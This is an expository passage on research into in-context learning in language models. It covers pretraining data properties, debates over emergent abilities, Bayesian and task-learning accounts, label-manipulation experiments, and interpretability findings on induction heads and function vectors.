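Few-shot prompts are harder to explain this way, because ordinary text rarely contains a list of inputs and outputs like the film-review prompt. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, proposed that models can learn to use such prompts from looser kinds of repetition. A medical article may contain the phrase "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013". The phrases follow a similar template, so the first helps a model predict that the second will end with a year. The researchers call such a pair a parallel structure.

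To find these pairs, they trained a small GPT-2 for one step on the earlier phrases in a passage and checked whether this raised the probability of the last token in a later phrase. Where the effect was strongest, they replaced that token with a random one. They then continued training four GPT-2 models on the damaged text. As a control, they continued training other copies on text with the same number of tokens replaced at random positions.

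The researchers then tested all the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb, with 64 to 128 demonstrations in the prompt. Accuracy above chance was 51.1% lower in models trained without the parallel structures than in models that had continued training on clean text, but only 1.5% lower in the control. The largest GPT-2 scored 24.0 points above chance without parallel structures and 41.2 in the control. After fine-tuning on 128 examples per task, however, the two versions did about equally well, at 62.4% and 62.1%. Removing the structures had therefore harmed the models' use of demonstrations much more than their ability to do the tasks. Exact repetition explained only part of the effect, since accuracy still fell by 37.9% when the researchers left repeated wording in place.

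One weakness of this design is that the models had already learned from normal text. The random tokens came exactly where earlier text would have helped, so the further training may have taught the models to ignore earlier text, which is different from never having learned to use it. Chen and colleagues would have preferred to train models from scratch, but could not afford to.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a small transformer from scratch on images rather than text. Each training sequence contained eight handwritten characters from various alphabets, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth character whose label the transformer had to predict. In the basic version, each type of character always had the same label, so the transformer could either memorize the label or, if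 the character had already appeared in the sequence, copy it from there. The researchers then tested the transformer on new characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so memorized labels didn't help and guessing would be right half the time.

The network learned to use the sequence only if the training data had two properties that are common in ordinary text. The data had to be bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in the same sequence, and it had to include many types of character, each of them rare. Performance improved as the number of types rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800. Similarly, a surname in a newspaper may be rare overall but appear ten times in one article. A reader who has never seen the name has to rely on what the article says about that person.

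These networks were bad at memorizing labels when every type of character was equally common. Chan and colleagues trained one network that could both memorize labels and use the sequence by making a character's frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the most common character appeared twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth. The network memorized the labels of the common characters and used the sequence to label new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow the same rule.

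The type of network also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, never scored above chance on the new characters, despite having the same training data and number of parameters as the transformers. So the training objective alone does not produce in-context learning, which in these experiments also required a transformer and the right kind of data. The experiments used labelled images, so the results may not fully carry over to text.

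### Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Performance on some tasks appears to improve abruptly as models get larger, though one might expect it to improve gradually with text prediction if doing tasks depends on predicting text well. On the entailment test ANLI, for example, only the largest GPT-3 model did clearly better than chance. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, they argue, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models.

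Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from how researchers keep score. According to *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), they consider emergence a "mirage" that appears only under nonlinear or discontinuous metrics. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the answer only counts if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, the expected score is p¹⁰:

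| Accuracy per token (p) | Share of answers fully correct (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49. If p improved steadily with model size, smaller models would seem to have no ability, and then the score would rise sharply in larger models. Someone who had plotted p instead could have predicted that rise.

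ANLI answers are short labels, so this calculation does not apply to them, but multiple-choice scores can also hide progress. Suppose a small model gives the correct label a probability of 0.20 and one of the wrong labels 0.50, while a larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. Both models get the question wrong, even though the larger one is much closer. If the correct label becomes the most probable one on many questions at about the same model size, accuracy will jump.

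This makes jumps less mysterious, but they can still matter in practice. A computer command with one wrong token out of ten may not run, so its user cares about the share of fully correct answers. Researchers also have to check for each task whether some smoother measure was improving among the smaller models.

Some thresholds may also be real. *Mechanism and Emergence* describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, the processing stages that a network applies one after another. The paper treats this as strong evidence against the mirage view. The result shows that adding layers can make a new ability possible, but not that this caused the jumps on ordinary benchmarks. Developers usually enlarge a model in several ways at once. The four GPT-2 models, for example, range from 12 to 48 layers, but the larger ones also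 use more numbers to represent each token.

More recent surveys still describe abilities as emergent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt improvements on particular tasks and regards them as inherently unpredictable. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) list in-context learning among the phenomena absent from smaller models. But whether smaller models lack it depends on the task and on what counts as small. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, scored 17.3 points above chance after further training on clean text. The next size up scored 34.8, and the two largest scored just under 39. Even the smallest model could learn these simple tasks from demonstrations, and the largest gain from increasing model size came well below the size of GPT-3.

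## Do examples in a prompt teach a new task or identify a known one?

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns anything new from demonstrations. A model given three labelled film reviews might learn from them how to judge sentiment, or it might have acquired that ability in pre-training and use the reviews only to identify the task. Brown and colleagues suspected that the answer varies by task. They thought models might learn from demonstrations how to unscramble words, but that the ability to translate must come from pre-training.

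In 2023, Pan and colleagues named the two possibilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, a model uses demonstrations to identify a task it could already do. In task learning, it uses them to learn a relation between inputs and outputs that it had not learned in training. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributes. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues describe some studies that attribute in-context learning to memorizing vast amounts of data and others that attribute it to a general symbolic algorithm.

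### The Bayesian account

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) showed how task recognition could follow from ordinary text prediction. Documents tend to follow a consistent pattern. For example, a short biography usually gives a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the kind of document from its opening. The same inference would help with a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". If the model infers that the examples pair names with nationalities, it will answer "Polish".

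In this account, the model's prediction is an average over possible tasks, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks, and each task is weighted by its probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the task's probability before the prompt is seen (the prior) times the probability that the task would produce such a prompt (the likelihood).

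Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a prior probability of 0.9 to the task of labelling the sentiment of film reviews and 0.1 to labelling it in reverse. Either task produces the wrong label 5% of the time. A reversed label, such as "negative" after a glowing review, therefore has a likelihood of 0.05 under ordinary labelling and 0.95 under reversed labelling. After two reversed demonstrations, the prior times the likelihood is 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.00225 for ordinary labelling and 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.09025 for reversed labelling. Dividing the second value by the sum of both gives reversed labelling a probability of 0.98.

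| Demonstrations | P(ordinary labelling) | P(reversed labelling) | P("positive") for a new glowing review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| One reversed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Two reversed | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Two reversed, two ordinary | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

In the last row the demonstrations cancel out, and the probabilities return to the prior.

The example assumes that the model has the correct priors and error rates, and that each demonstration is independent of the others once the task is fixed, so their order makes no difference. It also assumes that no third task is possible. If someone labelled the reviews by whether they had an even number of words, the probability of that task would stay at zero after any number of demonstrations, because its prior is zero. The example can therefore only describe task recognition, and can't show that task learning doesn't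 happen.

Xie and colleagues similarly assume in their proofs that the model has matched the distribution of its training text exactly, and that the task in the prompt is one of those behind the training documents. Prompts still do not look like training documents; a real biography, for example, does not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They prove that predictions nevertheless approach the best possible ones as demonstrations are added, provided that each demonstration carries more information about the task than the odd format takes away. Longer demonstrations also reduce the error, so the inputs can help identify the task independently of the labels.

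They then trained small networks on artificial documents with hidden tasks of this kind, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. Recurrent networks also learned to use the demonstrations, though Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks had failed to do so with images of handwritten characters. Larger networks made better use of demonstrations even when they were no better at predicting the training text, a result the theory does not cover.

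Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, extended this kind of analysis to limited numbers of demonstrations. They also assumed that training text comes from a mixture of hidden tasks, and concluded that, under this assumption, in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that earlier work argued for the Bayesian view in toy domains, and develops a version of it for large models.

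### Random labels and reversed labels

If demonstrations only identify a task, their labels may not need to be correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* with six models, ranging from one with 774 million parameters to GPT-3. They used 26 datasets (six for the two largest models) and put 16 demonstrations in each prompt. In one condition, they replaced every label with one drawn at random from the permitted set, so a negative review might be labelled "positive". Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, depending on the model. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and models usually still scored much higher with randomly labelled demonstrations than with none.

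Other changes to the demonstrations did more harm. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences from elsewhere, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tested. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the input. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels were about as useful as no demonstrations, or worse. The models seem to have mainly picked up the permitted answers, the type of text and the layout.

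The Bayesian example can reproduce this with one more task, writing a star rating. The model starts with a probability of 0.5 for star ratings, 0.45 for ordinary labelling and 0.05 for reversed labelling. A star rating is very unlikely to begin with "positive" or "negative", so each word has a probability of 0.001 under that task. With no demonstrations, "positive" has a probability of 0.43 after a glowing review. Adding two demonstrations, one labelled correctly and one labelled wrongly, raises this to 0.86, because they almost rule out star ratings but leave the odds of ordinary against reversed labelling at nine to one.

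*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels instead of randomizing them. It used 16 demonstrations per class and marked answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the reversed demonstrations perfectly would score 0%. With every label reversed, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, a post-trained OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The largest PaLM model fell to 31%. Small models mostly stayed at or above 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, so the reversed labels made it less accurate but did not make it consistently reverse its answers.

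Random labels and reversed labels provide different evidence, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict those of Min and colleagues. In the Bayesian example, random labels tend to cancel out, while reversed labels reinforce one another. The two teams also studied different models. The largest model in the random-label experiment was GPT-3, which did not follow reversed labels in the later experiment. When Min and colleagues made every label in the prompt wrong, the two models they tested, with up to 6 billion parameters, still did better than with no demonstrations.

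The Bayesian example, however, makes models look more responsive to demonstrations than they are. Suppose a model initially treats ordinary labelling as a million times more likely than reversed labelling. Each reversed demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of reversal by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and 19⁵ is about 2.5 million, so five demonstrations would be enough to make reversal more likely. GPT-3 had 32 and reached only chance accuracy. A strong prior alone can't explain this. Either GPT-3 treated each label as much weaker evidence, or it was not doing this calculation.

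### What accuracy scores missed

Yoo and colleagues repeated the random-label test in 2022, and their results varied significantly between tasks and models, according to Kossen, Gal and Rainforth's *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023). Min and colleagues' results also varied around their averages. On a set of sentences from financial news, random labels lowered one 6-billion-parameter model's score by nearly 14 points.

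Kossen and colleagues measured probabilities instead of accuracy, because accuracy can fail to show a loss of certainty, just as it can fail to show gradual progress as models grow. They tested open-weight models from the LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon families on nine tasks. They ran a model once on a long prompt to get its prediction for each demonstration's label based on the demonstrations before it, then tracked how the predictions changed from the first demonstration to the last.

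When ordinary demonstrations beat guessing, randomizing their labels almost always made the model's probabilities significantly worse. With LLaMa-2's 70-billion-parameter model, this happened on all nine tasks. The effect was stronger with longer prompts and larger models. Min and colleagues may have seen so little effect because their main tests used a fixed 16 demonstrations and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters.

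A Bayesian would expect uncertainty to grow if one of the possible tasks is "the labels follow no rule". Under that task, each label has a probability of 0.5, so an ordinary label and a reversed one together have a likelihood of 0.25. Under ordinary labelling, their likelihood is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Each such pair therefore favours "no rule" by a factor of 5.3, and eight pairs favour it by a factor of about 590,000. After 16 random labels, an ideal reasoner who had given "no rule" a one-in-a-thousand chance would be almost sure that the labels meant nothing. Min and colleagues' models went on labelling nearly as well as before, so they moved away from the familiar task much more slowly than an ideal reasoner would.

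### Unfamiliar labels and unfamiliar relations

To test for task learning, researchers have to remove the clues that let a model recognise the task. Pan and colleagues did this by replacing the labels in the demonstrations with arbitrary symbols. They found that models could do better than chance through recognition alone, but recognition improved little with larger models or more demonstrations, while task learning improved with both.

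Lu and colleagues got a similar result by replacing the labels "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". Small models did much worse with the new labels, while large models lost little accuracy. On RTE, a textual entailment test, PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters scored around chance, but the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it.

But this requires little learning. A model that can already separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones only has to infer which group is labelled "foo".

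Kossen and colleagues set a harder test using private messages between two of the paper's authors. The model had to identify who wrote each message. The messages could not have been in the training data, so a model could learn how the two writers' styles differed only from the prompt. Almost every model did better than guessing, and larger LLaMa-2 models did better than smaller ones. The models may well have had some general ability to identify authors by style, but they must have learned about these two authors from the demonstrations.

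Kossen and colleagues also found that, with reversed labels, their models beat guessing but remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap stopped closing as the context window filled up. An instruction explaining that the labels were reversed helped at first but then made no further difference. They concluded that demonstrations could not fully overcome preferences from pre-training, and disputed Lu and colleagues' claim that large models can override them. The disagreement is partly over what counts as overriding a preference, since a model can reverse most of its answers and still be less certain of them than usual.

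The order of the demonstrations mattered too. When one half of a prompt had ordinary labels and the other half had reversed labels, the models leaned towards the labelling in the second half. The simple Bayesian example would treat both orders the same. A more elaborate version could allow the rule to change partway through the text, and would then give recent demonstrations more weight. The result therefore counts against the simple version but does not rule out Bayesian accounts in general.

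### How varied training leads to success on unseen tasks

These experiments show that models can learn some new relations from a prompt, but they don't explain how pre-training makes this possible. Some researchers have proposed that the network runs a learning procedure such as gradient descent while processing the prompt. Others have asked what kind of training data would lead to this ability, and studied small networks on problems whose ideal solutions they can calculate.

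Raventós and colleagues introduced one such problem in 2023. Each training sequence consists of points that lie close to a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions), and the network predicts the height of the last point. All the lines come from a fixed pool. After training, the researchers test the network on points from a line outside the pool.

There are two good strategies for this, which give the same answers for familiar lines and different answers for new ones. Suppose the pool contains only two lines through the origin, with slopes of 1 and −1, and the prompt shows a height of 2 at x = 1 and a height of 4 at x = 2. These points lie on a line with a slope of 2. A memorizing strategy compares the points with the lines in the pool, finds that the slope of 1 fits better, and predicts a height of 3 at x = 3. A generalizing strategy fits a new line to the points. In this problem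 the best way to do that is ridge regression, which pulls the slope slightly towards zero to allow for noise:

slope = Σxy / (Σx² + noise variance) = 10 / (5 + 0.25) = 1.90

With a noise variance of 0.25, the generalizing strategy predicts a height of 5.7, close to the true value of 6. Raventós and colleagues found that networks behaved like the memorizing strategy when trained on a small pool and like the generalizing one when the pool was varied enough.

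Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same pattern when networks fit lines, classified items, and estimated the mix of balls in an urn. They point out that both strategies are Bayesian and differ only in their priors. The memorizing strategy's prior covers only tasks that appeared in training, while the generalizing strategy's prior covers every task that could have appeared. This weakens the contrast between identifying a task and learning one. A network that picks one line from an infinite set is identifying a task in the Bayesian sense, even if it has never encountered that line.

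Wurgaft and colleagues also found that, with moderately varied pools, networks generalized early in training and later switched to memorizing. They explain this as a trade-off. Memorizing predicts the training sequences better but is more complex, and networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. Their model of this trade-off has three adjustable numbers and predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly without access to the networks' parameters.

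These networks can generalize even though memorizing the pool gives a lower training loss. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied the line problem using kernel regression, a simpler method that bases its predictions on a fixed measure of similarity between new inputs and training examples. As the number of training examples increases, the method first learns the average of the lines in the pool, then comes close to the generalizing strategy, and finally memorizes the pool. In one experiment with a pool of 16 tasks, the error on new tasks fell and then rose, while the error on familiar tasks kept falling. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the generalizing strategy is roughly a simplified version of the memorizing one, which the method reaches before it has learned the finer details of the pool.

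They also tested transformers, and substantially delayed memorization by adjusting the pool's finer statistical details to match those of the full range of possible tasks, without adding any tasks. This suggests that a large pool helps because it resembles the full range more closely, not because of the number of tasks as such.

These results complicate Radford and colleagues' argument that better text prediction leads to better performance on tasks. In the line problem, a network with the lowest possible loss would fail on new lines. It's not clear whether large language models could ever reach a similar point. Nobody has a list of the tasks in web text, and they may be too varied for a model to come close to memorizing them all.

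### Hundreds of demonstrations

Kossen and colleagues could not tell what would happen to reversed labels in longer prompts, because their models' context windows were already full. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues tested longer prompts on a version of Google's Gemini with a much larger window. They found that results on many tasks continued to improve with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. They also reported that this many demonstrations could overcome preferences from pre-training, so the plateau that Kossen and colleagues saw may partly reflect short prompts. De Wynter points out in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) that Agarwal and colleagues' main results came from a single model.

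A long prompt can also hold teaching materials. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and several hundred translated sentences for Kalamang, a language from western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported that the model could then translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Later that year, Aycock and colleagues tested the grammar book's explanations and translated examples separately and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. The model had learned something about an unfamiliar language, but mostly from input-output pairs like those in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

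### A stricter test of learning

De Wynter asked whether in-context learning meets a formal definition of learning. The definition comes from a branch of theory known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner f sees examples of an unknown rule c, which assigns a label to every input. Its error is the share of inputs for which f(x) differs from c(x). The learner then faces a new set of examples, E, whose inputs may come from a different distribution. It has learned the rule if its error on E is very likely to be small:

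P(error(f, E) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and 1 − δ is the required level of confidence. The definition does not require a learner to store what it has learned, so a language model with fixed parameters can qualify. PAC learning normally tests a learner on inputs from the same distribution as its examples, but de Wynter also requires success on other distributions.

De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine artificial tasks with up to 100 demonstrations. Most inputs were strings of symbols, grids or sequences of moves, to limit how much the models could rely on familiar language. Each task had one test set that resembled the demonstrations and four that differed from them to increasing degrees. De Wynter also mislabelled 5% of the entries, so a model that had learned the rule would score about 95%. He collected about 1.9 million predictions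 from each model.

The table gives results for six of the tasks. Each language-model score is an average over the models, with the prompt type and number of demonstrations that worked best for that task. For the stack and reversal tasks, the averages leave out models that ran out of tokens. The last column gives the score of the best of three conventional machine-learning methods.

| Task | Language models (%) | Conventional method (%) |
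|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 87 |
| Does it contain an even number of zeros? | 80 | 95 |
| Do these operations on a stack of symbols give this result? | 73 | 72 |
| Is the second string the first one reversed? | 61 | 72 |
| Do these moves lead out of the maze? | 63 | not tested |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16 | not tested |

All the tasks but the last are yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. The models nearly solved the "abcabb" task but did little better than guessing on the maze, though de Wynter classes both as solvable by the same simple type of machine. On the vending-machine task, additional demonstrations hardly helped. The comparison with conventional methods is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the conventional methods trained on 2,000 examples, while the longest prompts contained 100.

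On most tasks, accuracy improved with more demonstrations, and the best averages usually came with 50 or 100. De Wynter also replaced the instructions with random words. This lowered accuracy a lot when there were few demonstrations, but with many of them the models did about as well as with real instructions. In those cases the models must have got the task from the demonstrations, which is good evidence of task learning.

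The models did worse as the test inputs became less like the demonstrations. Accuracy fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, even though these prompts gave the best results on four of the tasks. De Wynter concludes that the models partly relied on accidental patterns in the demonstrations, and that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one.

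The uneven results across tasks support this conclusion better than the declines on changed inputs, which de Wynter describes as slight on average. The conventional methods also got worse on changed inputs in every task except the one about zeros, so this definition would exclude much of ordinary machine learning too. The study left out reasoning models, some of which perform worse when given demonstrations. De Wynter expects reasoning models to score higher but have similar weaknesses.

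### Which answer fits which task

When both the task and its labels are familiar, as with film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", demonstrations mostly help the model recognise what to do. Min and colleagues point out that whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. Their models made little use of which label went with which input, so they were not learning in the strict sense, but they did adapt to the permitted answers and the format, which is learning in a broader sense. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) applies the term "in-context learning" even more broadly, to any case in which earlier text substantially improves the prediction of later text.

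When the task is familiar but the labels are arbitrary or reversed, the model has to learn the labels from the prompt. Larger models are better at this, and more demonstrations help. The private messages and Kalamang required more learning, because the model needed facts it could not have got from pre-training. In both cases it could still draw on a broader ability, such as telling writers apart or translating between other languages.

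Artificial rules are the closest to entirely new tasks, and their results are the hardest to predict. De Wynter's models learned one rule almost perfectly but made no progress on another. A rule's formal difficulty poorly predicted how well they did.

Examples in a prompt need more care when they teach a new task than when they identify a known one. For ordinary film reviews, one wrong label among the examples will probably do little harm. A company that wants to sort complaints by its own internal categories should check its labels more carefully and provide more examples, because the model can learn what the categories mean only from those examples.

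## What happens inside the network when it reads the examples?

In the experiments in the previous section, researchers varied the prompt and compared the answers. With an open-weight model, they can also record and change the numbers that the network computes as it produces an answer. Researchers have proposed three mechanisms for in-context learning: pairs of attention heads that complete repeated patterns, a single vector that represents the task, and a form of gradient descent that the network carries out as it processes the prompt.

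### Attention

A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers, or vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer. After the last layer, the last token's vector determines the probability distribution for the next token. Attention is the only step in a layer that moves information from one token's vector to another's, so a demonstration can affect the answer only through attention.

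An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's vector by fixed matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query q, the key k and the value v. (This "query" has nothing to do with querying a model.) To update a token, the head compares the token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions:

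weight on token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d)

output = Σⱼ (weight on token j) × vⱼ

Here d is the length of the keys, and q · k means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results. If the scaled products for three tokens are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the output consists mostly of the first token's value. The network multiplies this output by one more matrix and adds the result to the token's vector. The weights depend on the text, although the matrices stay the same for every prompt. Researchers say a head "attends to" the tokens with high weights. GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 in total.

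### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that most in-context learning comes from pairs of heads that complete repeated patterns. Take the text "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs", and treat each word as one token. A first head, in an early layer, attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information about that token forward:

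| Position | Token | Preceding token, copied by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs |
| 3 | smiled | Dursley |
| 4 | . | smiled |
| 5 | Mrs | . |

A second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. At position 5 it computes its query from the token there, "Mrs", but its keys from the copied information in the last column. The best match is position 2, so the head attends to that position and copies its token, "Dursley", which raises that token's score as the next word. Because the second head uses the output of the first, a standard transformer needs at least two layers to do this. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens.

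Literal copying would help little with the film-review prompt. In the demonstrations, "positive" follows "Sentiment:" twice and "negative" follows it once, so a copying head would raise the scores of both labels regardless of the new review's content. To favour the correct label, the head would have to match the new review with earlier reviews of the same kind. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some heads in large models match on meaning in this way. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found an induction head that also worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is a fruit or an animal. At each colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct type.

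The team followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Potter" became harder to predict after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

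Two interventions support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. A one-layer model normally had no induction heads and showed no jump in in-context learning. When the researchers changed the attention formula so that one layer could match on the preceding token, the one-layer model improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. The researchers also removed induction heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, this eliminated almost all in-context learning.

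Olsson and colleagues did not run removal experiments on their full-scale models. Their argument for those models relies mainly on timing, tracked with as few as 15 snapshots of a training run, and on the resemblance between small and large models. They point out that another change might explain the timing. If the network learns to combine the work of different layers during this period, induction heads would appear together with other mechanisms that need the same ability, and those other mechanisms could account for part of the improvement.

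Theorists have since worked out how an induction head forms, though only in a simplified setting. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. They found that the training time before the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length makes the head take about four times as long to appear.

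### Task vectors and function vectors

The second line of research uses activation patching. An activation is any number or vector that a network computes while it runs. A researcher runs the network on one prompt, saves an activation, and inserts it while the network processes another prompt. If the answer to the second prompt shifts toward the answer to the first, the activation carried information that later layers use. A difference in an activation between two prompts is weaker evidence, because it may not affect the answer.

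Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, patched the vector of a single token. For a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", they saved the vector of the last arrow at a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations and replaced the arrow's vector at that layer with the saved one. The saved vector cannot contain the answer "Yellow", because corn was not in the first prompt. If the model answers "Yellow", the vector must represent the task of naming colours.

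Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with demonstrations. Without the vector, they reached only 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector that conflicted with the demonstrations in the prompt. In one test, the demonstrations paired each list with its last item, while the vector came from prompts that paired lists with their first item. The model gave the first item in 78% of cases, even though it could still attend to the demonstrations.

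Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced information about the task to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output at the end of prompts with ten correct demonstrations of a task. They then shuffled the labels in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer specified the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads, out of 448, whose replacement most raised the probability of the correct answer. They added up these heads' average outputs for a task and called the sum a function vector.

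To test it, they added the vector to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six tasks such as naming a word's opposite or a country's capital. The average covers only inputs the model answers correctly with ten ordinary demonstrations, so 100 would mean the vector completely replaced the demonstrations.

| Model | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector |
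|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed text of the form 'The word "x", means', adding the vector for opposites raised how often it gave the word's opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%. The gap between the two "with vector" columns suggests that demonstrations also supply information the vector lacks, such as the format and the kind of answer, which they show even when their labels are shuffled.

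A function vector triggers a task rather than carrying it out. Adding it in the late layers had little effect, which suggests that later layers have to process it further. A vector of a few thousand numbers is also unlikely to store the opposite of every English word, so the model's parameters presumably supply the opposites. This fits task recognition well, at least for familiar tasks like these. How the network forms the vector is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, and describes its workings as still poorly understood.

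### Which heads matter for few-shot accuracy?

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found little overlap between the strongest induction heads and the heads that contribute most to function vectors. They scored every head in 12 open-weight models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on how strongly it attended to the right token in repeated random sequences and on how much it contributed to a function vector. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But heads that scored high on one measure usually scored fairly high on the other.

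They then disabled heads by replacing each head's output with an average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Disabling the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads, as in earlier studies. But some of those induction heads also contributed to function vectors. When they disabled only induction heads that were not also top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as when random heads were disabled. Disabling function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head were about equally important.

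Yin and Steinhardt's results differ from those of Olsson and colleagues mainly because Yin and Steinhardt tracked correct answers to few-shot prompts, while Olsson and colleagues tracked loss late in a text. When loss was the measure, induction heads again mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads can copy often-repeated names in a text, but the answer to a new few-shot question may not appear in the prompt.

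The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected those heads by their effect on few-shot answers, and induction heads by their attention to random tokens. They tested the heads on separate tasks, which rules out the simplest form of circularity, but the selection tasks still resembled the test tasks more closely than random tokens did.

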